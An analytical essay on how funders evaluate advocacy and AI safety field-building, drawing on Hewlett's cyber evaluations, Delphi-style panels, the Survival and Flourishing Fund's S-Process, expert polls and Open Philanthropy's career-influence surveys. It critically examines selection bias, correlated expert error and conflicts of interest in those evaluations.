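In their Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Teles and Schmitt suggested that funders evaluate advocates instead of particular acts of advocacy. An election can decide the outcome of one campaign, but an organisation runs many, and a funder can watch how it responds to each. They would look at how well the organisation adapts and whether it attracts talented people, gathers good political intelligence and coordinates its own staff.

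They advised judging a whole portfolio of grants for the same reason, since good and bad luck should partly cancel out over many grants. They recommended funding a wide range of organisations and strategies, including odd ones, and looking for what investors call "alpha", a return above the average. That is hard to identify in advocacy because nobody knows how much policy change an average set of grants produces, whereas investors can look up the market's average return. Luck also may not cancel out when one event affects many grants at once, as when a presidential election made most of MacArthur's nuclear work harder.

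Teles and Schmitt compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who reads official reports knowing they have gaps, talks to informants of varying honesty, and learns something even from the lies. This kind of judgment takes years of contact with the people involved, so they wanted foundations to keep evaluators for a long time. They admired conservative foundations whose officers spent much of their time reading what grantees wrote, and thought events had repeatedly proved this approach right. But they named no foundation that trusted its officers' judgment and turned out to be wrong, so readers can't tell how often the approach fails.

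Teles and Schmitt thought the most important knowledge came from "network evaluation", which means finding out an organisation's reputation and influence among those who work on the same issue. The evaluator asks whom people trust, who does good work and whom policymakers take seriously. A map of contacts can show which groups are central, but Teles and Schmitt thought quantitative methods could not capture influence itself.

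Teles and Schmitt acknowledged that informants can be unreliable. Groups competing for the same money may judge each other too harshly, friends may be too generous, and all advocates have reason to overstate their own importance. A consultant hired by the foundation may not hear the truth, because people admit their problems only to those they trust. That leaves the foundation's own officers, who have long relationships with the informants. But the officers also approved the grants, and their informants may want more money from them, a conflict of interest that Teles and Schmitt did not address.

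Reputation can also lag behind good work. One of their own examples is MoveOn.org, which became one of the most effective advocacy groups in the United States by asking its members for small, repeated actions. For years after its founding in 1998, it attracted scepticism because it didn't work like a traditional membership organisation. An evaluator using network evaluation in those years might have advised against funding it.

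In 2023, Teles told Firetail that the article was "more of a shield than a sword", something people could use to resist unreasonable demands for proof. Schmitt acknowledged that he and Teles had known little about the work evaluators were already doing, which concedes part of Coffman and Beer's reply. Teles did approve of figures that an organisation collects to improve its own work, and praised the armed forces for routinely reviewing their operations afterwards. But he worried that such figures turn into an audit once a donor sees them.

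### Hewlett builds a field

The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative is probably the closest parallel to AI safety field-building among conventional foundations. From 2014 to 2023 Hewlett put $163.6 million, including 344 grants worth $157 million, into creating a field of experts who understood both computer security and public policy. The money went to university programmes, think tanks, fellowships, meetings and training for journalists. As in AI safety, there were few other funders, and outside events were drawing attention to the subject.

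Hewlett commissioned two evaluations that relied heavily on interviews. Camber Collective's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016) came roughly halfway through what was then a five-year commitment. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) came as Hewlett was leaving the field.

| | Mid-term study | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | More than 30, about half of them grantees and half outside experts | Hewlett staff, a sample of grantees, consultants who supported the initiative, and other funders |
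| Other evidence | Grant documents, a map of the network, three case studies of cyber policymaking and ten of building other fields or networks | Internal reports, scans of the field, earlier evaluations, and survey data that Camber Collective had collected |
| What Hewlett could still change | Most of its future grants | Almost nothing in this programme |

Hewlett had committed about 70% of the initiative's money to three grants of $15 million each, to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. But in the mid-term study, more than half of the interviewees, including many academics, had doubts about relying on universities. They thought that academics rarely studied what policymakers needed, published too slowly, and didn't know how to get their work to Washington. Every former policymaker in the sample had deep reservations about most academic research on the subject. Several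 said that in office they had no time to read papers and phoned someone they trusted when they needed advice.

A much smaller grant, of no more than about $500,000, had paid for an influential report by a Harvard group, "Don't Panic", but several prominent interviewees had never heard of it, and it had trouble reaching conservatives.

Camber Collective thought that some of the criticism came from jealousy or "sour grapes", but took a complaint seriously if enough people made it. Counting complaints is a poor way to rule out jealousy when the people complaining all wanted the same money. The former officials' views are better evidence, though there were only a handful of them, because they were the audience Hewlett hoped to reach and had less to gain if the universities lost their grants.

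Many of the experts interviewed also complained that a few famous people dominated the advice policymakers heard, even on subjects those people knew little about. Those people would have scored highly in a network evaluation, because being central to a network shows influence. A funder also has to find out whether their advice is good.

Hewlett's programme officer, Eli Sugarman, had input into the study's list of interviewees and was due to write the strategy memo that followed. Interviewees praised Sugarman as a master networker, which may be true, but many of them received grants from the programme. The interview guide also set out Hewlett's four hypotheses about how to build a network, followed by a question about whether people agreed with them. But interviewees had plenty of opportunity to criticise the initiative, because the interviews were confidential and the guide included direct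 questions about what had missed the mark and whether Hewlett was doing any damage.

Some of the study's favourable findings had thinner support. It described fellowships as a high-return investment, based partly on one Stanford student whom Hewlett had funded for 18 months at the Federal Communications Commission. The student believed that the placement had more impact than anything he had done before in his career, and colleagues agreed. The study also had little evidence on long-term results, because nearly half of the network-building grants were less than a year old and about half had not yet produced a written report.

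The study may have affected Hewlett's grantmaking. Camber had recommended concentrating on the best performers, and when Hewlett renewed the initiative in 2017, it moved from spreading money across many think tanks to making larger, longer grants to fewer of them. Teles and Schmitt had advised the opposite.

The final evaluation was much more favourable. Informing Change reported that interviewees agreed Hewlett had consistently met needs as they arose and was leaving a much better supply of trained people. Enrolment had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, and other universities had started similar programmes. But demand for graduates with this training was still low, so it isn't clear how useful the extra enrolment was.

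Most of the groups on the list of interviewees had worked for Hewlett or taken its money. They were well placed to notice problems in how it treated grantees, and they reported that Hewlett had brought in colleges serving minority students too late for them to benefit from much of its help. They also reported that its large early grants may have led other funders to think their money wasn't needed. These interviewees were less likely to notice if officials ignored the research. The executive summary also quotes some "field experts", but does not include them in its list of interviewees. Nor does it return to whether the $45 million for three universities would have done more good elsewhere, a question that had puzzled outsiders in 2016.

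Near the end, Informing Change wrote that the field had made substantial gains and that, "regardless of whether they are due to" the initiative's direct or indirect contributions, they were "a cause for celebration". This may mean only that it doesn't matter whether Hewlett helped directly or indirectly. But a funder deciding whether to pay for something similar needs to know how much of the growth would have happened anyway. Camber had named several events that drew attention to the subject without Hewlett's help, including Apple's dispute with the FBI over encryption and an October 2016 attack that took down major websites across North America.

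In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation was confident that the initiative had been "indispensable" but admitted that this was harder to prove. It concluded that it had both created a wave of interest and ridden one, citing Informing Change's finding that the evidence strongly supported most grantees' assessment. Much of that evidence came from grantees themselves, so this reasoning is close to circular. Hewlett also paid scholars at George Washington University to track how media coverage of the subject had changed over the ten years. Such a study could have found no improvement regardless of what the grantees thought, but it could not by itself show what caused any improvement.

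Hewlett's evaluators sometimes report disappointing results, even at the end of a project. *Combatting Digital Disinformation*, which evaluated another of Hewlett's attempts to build a field, found uneven progress by the team's own measures. Its evidence did not support the idea that building a single field was possible and desirable.

### How a structured panel works

Interviewers talk to people one at a time and then decide how much weight to give each opinion. A structured panel makes this weighting visible. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s.

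Suppose a funder wants to know how many of the ten graduates who took AI safety jobs would have stayed out of the field without the ten-week course. It gives five judges the same files and proceeds as follows:

1. Each judge writes down an estimate and the reasons for it, without talking to the others. They answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8.
2. The organiser circulates the answers and reasons without names, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. The judge who said 8 had overlooked that four graduates applied for safety jobs before the course began. The judge who said 1 had missed a graduate who turned down a bank job because of it.
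3. The judges answer again. They now say 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
4. The organiser reports the median, which is 3, along with the range.

The range has narrowed because two judges corrected mistakes. In a real panel, some judges would also move towards the middle to avoid standing out, so the organiser should publish both the first and last answers.

All five judges may have assumed that each graduate who got a job added to the field, although the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. More rounds of feedback wouldn't help, because the judges can only share what at least one of them has thought of.

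### Ten judges who make the same mistake

Averaging works well when judges make different mistakes. Suppose ten experts each score a fellowship out of 100, and each is typically off by 20 points from the score they would give if they knew everything. If their errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel out, and the average will typically be off by about 6 points.

Their errors will be correlated if the experts have read the same essays, taken the same courses and heard about the fellowship from the same people. If every pair of judges has a correlation of ρ between their errors, n judges carry as much information as

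n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For a panel of ten, this gives:

| Correlation between judges' errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 points |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 11 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 15 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 18 points |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten opinions give the funder little more information than one. Adding another ten judges of the same kind would reduce the typical error by only about a tenth of a point.

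The panel would also look much more reliable than it is, because judges who share most of their error tend to agree even when they are wrong. Their scores would typically differ from the panel's average by only about 9 points. A funder who assumed the judges' errors were independent would conclude from this small spread that the average was accurate to within about 3 points, when it is typically off by 18.

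A judge from outside the group can help a lot. If one outsider is as accurate as each insider but makes unrelated mistakes, giving that person the same weight as the entire panel cuts the typical error from 18 points to about 13. But outsiders usually know less, and if the outsider is typically off by 40 points, the same weighting raises the error to about 22. Funders therefore have a reason to prefer insiders besides convenience.

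When the right answer is unknown, a funder can't directly measure how correlated experts' errors are. It could estimate the correlation from questions that do get answers, such as whether a grantee will hire two researchers by a certain date. If experts tend to be wrong about the same grantees, their errors on harder questions are probably correlated too. Experts in AI safety likely share the assumptions that the field does more good than harm and that more researchers will make AI safer. Some critics reject the first assumption, but they seldom sit on the field's panels.

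### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Some AI safety money goes through a panel that deliberately avoids averaging its members' judgments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve judges, called recommenders, helped Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, decide on grants of about $34 million. Six sat on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track, but all could consider any eligible application.

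Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Software uses these estimates to simulate how that recommender would spend a budget. In an early round, in 2021, the simulated recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to the best remaining use of money by their own estimates. Recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates before the process ends, much as in a second Delphi round. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

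The fund says it generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes. Suppose two recommenders give one fellowship scores of 9 and 1 out of ten, and both give another a 6. The second has the higher average, but under this process the recommender who gave the first a 9 can still fund it. In 2025 the fund also simulated an extra recommender with the average of everyone's views, which accounted for only about a tenth of the money.

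This is a sensible response to correlated error, because an unusual opinion can still direct money. But it also gives the most influence to the judge who most overrates a project. If ten judges are each typically off by 20 points and their errors are independent, the most enthusiastic of them will overrate a project by about 30 points on average. Limited budgets reduce the problem, since judges have to prefer a project to everything else they could fund. Recommenders can also publicly reject a recommendation, as happened with two of the recommendations listed in 2025, but this doesn't stop the grant.

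The published amounts differ widely between tracks. The freedom track recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation that runs fellowships, while the main track recommended $12,000. The main track recommended $289,000 for MATS, and the other two recommended nothing. These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because once one recommender has recommended a million dollars for an applicant, another may see little value in adding more, even if both think highly of it.

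A recommendation of zero is especially hard to interpret. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), written after Mowshowitz served on the freedom track, explains a decision to give low priority to all talent development. Mowshowitz saw plenty of good direct work to fund and expected other recommenders to favour training. A training programme that received no money from this judge could not have inferred from that whether its work was good.

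The funder has a large say in who the judges are. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), its staff draw up a list of candidates with the funder and invite people from it. In 2021 Tallinn chose the candidates, and the final selection was partly random. For 2026 SFF also asked the public for suggestions and listed the expertise it wanted, such as legal work against concentrations of power. Recommenders change from round to round, though SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that at least three of the twelve in 2025 had also served in 2024.

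Many recommenders know the applicants personally. Mowshowitz discloses a seat on the board of the former parent organisation of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a website and conference venue used by the AI safety community. He considers Lightcone the best place to donate. The 2021 rules barred recommenders from funding applicants with whom they had a conflict of interest. In 2025 only $26,000 of the $1.3 million recommended for Lightcone came from Mowshowitz's track, so the grant mostly reflected other people's judgment.

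A recommender in the 2026 round published a harsh account of it, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The recommender had little training, read no application in full, and often used AI summaries. One experienced colleague's figures implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until the recommender objected. The organisation that runs the process replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals and skim the rest. It had told them to expect about 30 hours of work, which would allow 36 minutes for each of the 50 if they spent no time on the others. Mowshowitz, who worked more than the required hours in both 2024 and 2025, also had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

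Recommenders estimate what new money would achieve, and they use past results only as evidence for that estimate. The critic's complaint that matters most for evaluation is that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year. A recommender who was far too optimistic about a fellowship in 2024 might never find out, and neither might whoever judged its next application. The critic still thought the grants were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same money. That estimate is also one insider's judgment, and nobody has checked it against what the grantees went on to do.

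### Two polls of AI safety experts

In 2023 a programme officer at Open Philanthropy wanted to invite proposals for better ways to measure what AI language models can do in the real world. Such measurements could warn people of danger, but might also attract investment and speed up AI development. The officer worried about the "unilateralist's curse". If ten funders could each launch a risky project and nine think it harmful, the tenth may still go ahead, so whether such projects happen tends to depend on the most optimistic funder's judgment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process has the same weakness when a project could do harm.

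The officer therefore asked 47 senior people who worked full time on reducing risks from AI whether the project would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea.

Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents 25 to 18. The choice of the 47 people invited matters more than the missing replies. The officer picked them, but tried to include academics, policy specialists, staff of AI companies and sceptical researchers. The invitation opened by saying that the officer wanted to launch the project, and the replies were not anonymous. Open Philanthropy was the field's largest funder, so some people may have hesitated to object. A reader of the published results argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey.

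The officer could have received an unfavourable answer, and had said in advance that the poll was meant to find out whether a majority would want to stop the project. But that is an easy test to pass. People were asked to ignore other uses of the money and the officer's time, and one strong supporter thought there was about an even chance that the officer had something better to do. The poll therefore supports the claim that the project was unlikely to be harmful, but gives little evidence about whether it was a good use of resources.

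Of the 30 respondents, 25 rated the independence of their views 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. This suggests that most weren't simply copying others, but people are often unaware of the assumptions they share with colleagues. One respondent, who had no overall view, argued that measurements might give people a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for acting on a warning. A count of positive answers leaves out that argument, but the other 29 could have been asked to respond to it in a second round.

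Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, used a larger panel. The organisation wrote to 229 people in late 2022 and received 107 replies. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals, what overall plan they had for getting through the development of very powerful AI, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and when they expected such AI to arrive. Respondents could also suggest goals that the survey's designers had missed.

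For its survey, Rethink Priorities chose people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to effects on the distant future. They were a reasonable group for a funder with that outlook to ask about priorities. But the survey could not show whether the outlook had led the whole group to neglect something, because few people who reject it would have been on the list. Rethink Priorities at first shared the results only with readers who asked for access. It later opened them to anyone with the link, but still expected readers to follow its policy on sharing them.

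The experts in both polls judged whether a call for proposals would help or which goals deserved funding, not whether earlier grants had worked. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Rethink Priorities appears to have gone back to the same people to compare their answers with what happened. Such a follow-up would cost fairly little. Several years on, Rethink Priorities could check which of the 53 goals somebody had achieved and how well respondents had identified the useful ones.

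## Surveys that ask people what shaped their careers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has judged field-building mainly by asking people with promising careers what shaped those careers. It ran large surveys of this kind in 2020 and 2023. Respondents know things a panel of judges could not, such as which conversation led them to apply for a job. But they have to guess what they would have done without that conversation, and the funder decided whom to ask.

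### Whom the funder asked in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruism community, ran the first survey. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they wanted to learn which efforts had drawn people into longtermist work and helped them do more good there, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants. Longtermist work included AI safety, biosecurity and building the community.

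Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do an unusual amount of good, rather than typical members of these fields. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field. Rose and Zabel also wanted people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017, because they cared most about what programmes had done recently. Finally, they wanted people who knew effective altruism, or somebody in it, well enough not to find a long personal questionnaire strange.

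The survey went to 242 people and 217 replied, or about 90%, so nonresponse can't have distorted the results much. Most respondents took around three hours to complete it. Each could take $200 or give it to charity, which was modest pay for that much time.

The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. Someone who had come to AI safety through a conference paper, without meeting an effective altruist, was unlikely to be invited, so the choice of sample partly produced the finding that the effective altruism community had influenced respondents. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey covered, and leaders of several of those organisations advised on the survey's design.

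Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had open invitations and about ten times as many respondents, gave a rather different picture in the same year. In it, 32% of respondents named GiveWell, a charity evaluator, among the largest influences on their ability to do good. GiveWell is not among the ten or so influences that Rose picks out as the most important. Both results may be accurate, since the open survey reached many people with no interest in longtermist careers. A funder that wants to know "what works" therefore has to decide first which group of people it is asking about.

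### An open question and a list of 34 influences

The 2020 survey began with an open question, in which respondents listed everything since their teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, such as their siblings or classmates. They were told to think beyond effective altruism. They then chose the four factors that had mattered most.

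This was a good way to ask, because respondents could name any influence in their lives, not just the funder's grantees. The 867 answers included "supportive family" and a naturally open mind. Between 45% and 50% of the answers had a clear connection to effective altruism or neighbouring communities. That share could have been much lower, although the choice of respondents made this less likely.

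Later, respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, books, blogs, forums and types of local group, and rated how each had affected them. The team turned the ratings into points:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped me a lot | +10 |
| Helped me | +3 |
| Slightly helped me | +1 |
| No effect | 0 |
| Slightly hindered me | −1 |
| Hindered me | −3 |
| Hindered me a lot | −10 |

Respondents could use each of the two extreme answers at most three times. If a respondent gave one influence several ratings, the team averaged them. For example, someone who said a group had both helped and slightly hindered them contributed (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point, the same as someone who said it had slightly helped. Finally, respondents named the three influences on the list that had helped them most.

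The team calculated four measures for each influence. It used the open questions to count how often people chose the influence as one of their four main factors and how many people mentioned it at all. It used the list to calculate the influence's share of the points and how often it was in someone's top three.

The survey also asked whether some other event would have had a similar effect if a given factor had been missing. That is close to what a funder most needs to know, but none of the four published measures uses the answers.

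### Weighting people by the value of their careers

Rose and Zabel thought some respondents would do far more good than others, and that a programme deserved more credit for helping those people. With help from advisers, they weighted each respondent by their best guess at the value of that person's career. Two people with a weight of 10 counted as much as one with a weight of 20. To get an influence's weighted score, the team multiplied each person's points for it by that person's weight and added up the results.

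In an invented example, five people rate programme X and ten rate programme Y:

| | Ratings | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | One person of weight 5 gives 10 points, and four of weight 1 give 3 each | 10 + 12 = 22 | 50 + 12 = 62 |
| Y | Ten people of weight 1 give 3 points each | 30 | 30 |

Y scores higher without weights, but X scores twice as high as Y with them. The reversal depends entirely on the funder's opinion of one person's career. If that career is worth 1.5 times the others rather than five times, X scores only 27 and Y leads again.

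The weights make it easier for a funder's existing views to shape the result. If a funder thinks a certain type of job is especially valuable, programmes that steer people into it will score higher in the funder's survey. Leaving out the weights wouldn't make the result neutral either, because it would treat all careers as equally valuable, which hardly anyone believes.

Most of the real weights were below 100, and a few were much larger. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they'd had more time to do something impressive. The team gave the same weight to all six respondents who worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it, to avoid ranking colleagues. It kept the individual weights private.

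As a check, the team left out everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30% of respondents, and found that the main results barely changed. This suggests that the people the team knew least well had little effect on those results, but it is a weaker test of the few very high weights, where one mistake could distort the results most.

OpenAI, for example, scored much better with weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit OpenAI with increasing the good they would do. They may have been right, but people rarely think their own job is a mistake, and the funder had judged their careers valuable partly because they worked there.

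### Answers that changed with the question

Open Philanthropy's own score gave the clearest reason for caution. It ranked first or second on the measures based on the list, where respondents saw its name, but only 13th or 15th on those based on open questions. Local effective altruism groups, including student groups, showed the opposite pattern, ranking first or tied for first on the open questions and fourth or seventh on the list.

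The team suspected that people who see an organisation's name may answer the easier question of whether they like it. It also thought a list might remind people of real influences they had forgotten. For Open Philanthropy, respondents might also have been crediting it with the work of organisations it funded, and their answers were not anonymous to the funder, which many of them might one day ask for money. The team advised readers to mostly ignore this ranking.

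That advice was sensible, but the same worry applies less strongly to other results, because respondents could also try to please Open Philanthropy by praising its grantees. The team tried to counter this by urging people to criticise freely, even on a gut feeling, and by offering a separate form for anonymous comments.

Some respondents also contradicted themselves. The team looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had named something on the list as one of their four main factors, but later left it out of their top three in favour of something they had not named before. A factor in someone's top four should outrank one outside it. The team attributed the contradictions to the form, which was very long and required difficult introspection.

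Some rankings were also based on very few answers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, ranked third by unweighted mentions, although fewer than 16 people had named it among their four factors. Rose did no significance testing, partly because the sample was small. A reader replied that the data could have supported more statistical analysis than Rose assumed, because each respondent had rated many influences.

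The team recommended weighting the four measures about equally. By that standard, the strongest influences included 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, and the writings of philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Combining measures reduces the effect of any one badly worded question, but it doesn't reduce errors that all four share, such as those caused by the choice of respondents.

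Credit also depended on which categories the team compared. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit when the team compared them only with written works and discussion groups. When the team added conversations with particular people, the organisations' share fell to about 40% and individuals received 30%. A funder can support conversations between friends only indirectly, for example by paying for the retreat where they meet.

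The public report gives only the ten highest scores on each measure, because the team feared that low scores would hurt organisations' reputations more than the evidence justified. Outsiders therefore cannot see which grantees scored poorly or whether any of them lost funding as a result. Rose describes the survey as one of many inputs to the funder's decisions and reports no changes in its grantmaking policy.

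### A smaller gap than the funder expected

The survey did contradict one of the funder's beliefs. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts were more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The highest-scoring of the 34 influences had about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none had more than 10% of the total.

The survey could surprise its designers, which counts in its favour, but it was poorly suited to finding a hundredfold gap between influences. A respondent whose life a programme had transformed could give it only ten times as many points as a respondent it had slightly helped. Counting mentions had a similar limit, because 100 of the 217 respondents would have to name an influence for it to score 100 times higher than one named by a single person.

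The team also built the list from things it already expected to matter, so the comparison left out most of the efforts that had achieved nothing. It did not adjust the scores for cost, so a blog that one person writes in the evenings and a charity with a large staff could have the same score, although one might be a hundred times better value.

The open answers contained no major influence that was missing from the list. The closest was the blog *Wait But Why*, which had been important to only a few people. This suggests that the funder understood its own community well. The result is weaker evidence about the wider field, because advisers could recommend only people they knew.

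### Studying only the successes

Rose states the survey's largest limitation, which is that it is "primarily data about success stories". It captured very little about people who started towards this work and then left, or who might have started under other conditions. Because the survey selects on the outcome, it cannot show what share of a group's members went on to do anything useful.

Suppose that 20 out of 2,000 similar students eventually work in AI safety, and that five of the 20 were in a university group. A survey of those 20 people would find that 25% had been members, however many members the group had:

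| | If the group had 500 members | If it had 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Members who entered the field | 5 of 500, or 1% | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| Other students who entered the field | 15 of 1,500, or 1% | 15 of 1,900, or 0.8% |

In the first case, members were no more likely to enter the field than anyone else. In the second, they were about six times as likely. The funder would still have to compare them with similar people who did not take part to find out whether the group had changed their plans or attracted students who were already interested.

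Coefficient Giving's surveys asked people what had influenced them, not just what they had joined, so their answers contain more information than a membership list. But someone who would have entered the field anyway can still name a group they remember fondly as an influence.

The survey would also miss people the group had put off, which may be partly why hindrance made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. Rose expects the survey to contain a little information about people the group partly repelled, since some of them stayed. Influences associated with the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism and grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, got more negative responses than others.

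Complaints were fairly common in the open survey. About 57% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said that none of the listed factors had harmed their involvement in effective altruism, and roughly 43% did not say this. These are shares of people, which aren't directly comparable to the invited survey's shares of points, and the open survey missed anyone who had left for good. Still, the result suggests that the invited respondents had an unusually happy history with the movement.

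This bias matters most where the funder might use the results to expand a programme. Respondents to the 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age. Only five wished they had heard later. The team recognised that people might misremember how receptive they were as teenagers, but still took the answers as meaningful evidence for outreach in high schools. The sample could not have included anyone who heard about the ideas at 15, was put off by them and never came back.

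A similar problem affects the results for university groups. Respondents mentioned 66 local and university groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the points given to groups. Rose thought this might mean that groups at places such as Princeton and MIT could achieve much more. But the team pointed out that the four groups were also older than many of the others. The four groups might also have drawn students who would have found the field anyway.

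Quite a few respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Organising a group may well change a person's career more than attending it. But a group needs only a handful of organisers, so paying it to double its attendance would not double that benefit.

Rose has a good defence of studying successes. Very few people fit the survey's description, and it reached a substantial share of them. If even five of them say that something influenced them, Rose argues, a funder should want to know. A student group could be an excellent investment if it added one outstanding researcher to the field, even if its other 99 members left. A funder can see this without a success rate, but it needs to know how much the group cost, whether the researcher would have joined the field anyway, and whether the group put other people off the field.

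### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and promising early-career people. Bergal's 2026 article, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that about 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding when answering an open question about their four most important influences.

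| Influence | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 (25%) |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 (20%) |
| CEA's EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 (12%) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 (11%) |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 (4%) |
| MATS | 6 (2%) |

University groups and 80,000 Hours had also ranked highest on the open-ended questions in 2020. The repeated result is less likely to be due to chance, but the second sample had similar biases, because capacity-building organisations supplied some of the names and would tend to suggest people they had helped.

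The 60% figure also depends on how many programmes the team funds. If the team had started funding a popular conference a month before the survey, the percentage would have gone up before the money had changed anything. For the same reason, a funder that supports nearly everything in a small field will usually score well, even if its grants mostly pay for work that would have happened without them.

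Bergal warns that the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022 and should not be treated as current evidence about particular programmes. The 2020 survey had a similar delay. Its designers looked for recent arrivals, but the average respondent had first heard of the ideas in 2015, and most of the recorded effects dated from 2015 to 2018. People take several years to join the field and become well enough known for an adviser to recommend them.

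Over such a period, the funder's grants can change a lot. Bergal lists MATS first among the team's biggest grantees, but only six people named it in 2023. Three others, the research centre Constellation, the London workspace LISA and the journalism programme Tarbell, do not appear in the published results. The 60% figure is not evidence that these grantees are excellent, though they may be. Bergal infers only that the same broad kinds of programme still work.

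Bergal adds that the team tries to correct for some of the biases when it uses the data. It has not published the corrections, so readers can't tell how much they reduce the 60% figure.

### Nine people explain how they got there

Bergal could not share individual survey responses. Instead, Bergal asked nine people whose work seemed valuable how they had come to do it, and which influences had been most important or made the most difference. Bergal acknowledges that the nine were somewhat cherry-picked. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the summaries of their lives, but the comments on what influenced them are their own.

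The stories are more informative than the percentages in one respect. Some of the people describe what they would otherwise have done, and the answers vary widely:

| Person | Influence | What the person believes it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research | The MATS fellowship | Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" otherwise |
| Neel Nanda, researcher at Google DeepMind | Several, including a call with 80,000 Hours | Had expected to go into finance |
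| Max Nadeau, grantmaker at Coefficient Giving | A small workshop in 2022 | "A major acceleration" of a career |
| Catherine Brewer, grantmaker at Coefficient Giving | People at Oxford already thinking about AI safety | Took the subject seriously perhaps six months sooner |

A count of influences would include each of these as one mention. But in the first, an organisation is said to exist because of a programme, while in the last, the gain is about six months, plus whatever followed from it. Julian Hazell, one of the colleagues who endorsed Bergal's article, similarly credits a grant and a fellowship with a faster start but would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. If a survey asked everyone for this kind of estimate and published the results, even rough answers would give a funder a much better idea of what its money had achieved.

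Hobbhahn's story also shows the difference between recruiting somebody and helping them achieve more. He had owned a book on the dangers of AI since 2015, had prepared for years to work on the problem, and already had a research grant before he joined MATS, so MATS did not bring him into the field. If his account is right, MATS did something more valuable than recruiting him. An evaluator could check the account by asking his mentor and early colleagues when he first planned to start an organisation.

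Credit for Nanda's career would be harder to divide. His account includes a work of fan fiction he read at 14, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, the call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. He nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, so something clearly changed his plans. He says he already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to but had not thought to contact them. Each influence might have been necessary, or the later ones might have been interchangeable.

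Bergal argues from the surveys and stories that deliberate efforts have large and fairly predictable effects on careers, even though people's choices might seem too chaotic for that. But chance plays a large part in the stories. Nadeau calls the workshop "extremely random", and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research traces his job partly to a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat. Retreats plausibly make such lucky meetings more likely, which would support Bergal's argument, but the nine stories come from people who benefited, so they can't show how often such a meeting leads to nothing.

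Nadeau and Brewer work for the funder, and three others have worked on projects that its capacity-building team supports. More than half of the nine stories therefore end with someone joining the organisation that tells them or a project it pays for, partly because of whom Bergal knew to ask.

### How the evidence travelled

The survey supports a narrower claim than some that Bergal and others have since made. Bergal writes that programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, so they are a reasonable project for a wide range of people. A survey of successful people is a poor test of this, because they would remember the mediocre event that worked and not the many that bored people or put them off. Bergal also sees "massive amounts of evidence" for university groups, workshops for young people and remote research mentoring, and cites the testimonials as some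 of it.

80,000 Hours went further in its guide to careers in field-building. Under the heading "Fieldbuilding works", it reports that over 60% of several hundred people in the field cited a specific project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. It does not mention how the funder found those people or that most of the effects were several years old. It also links to the testimonials as examples. 80,000 Hours is a grantee that did very well in the survey, and it thanks Bergal for comments on a draft, so the guide is not independent confirmation, though a reader could easily take it for that.

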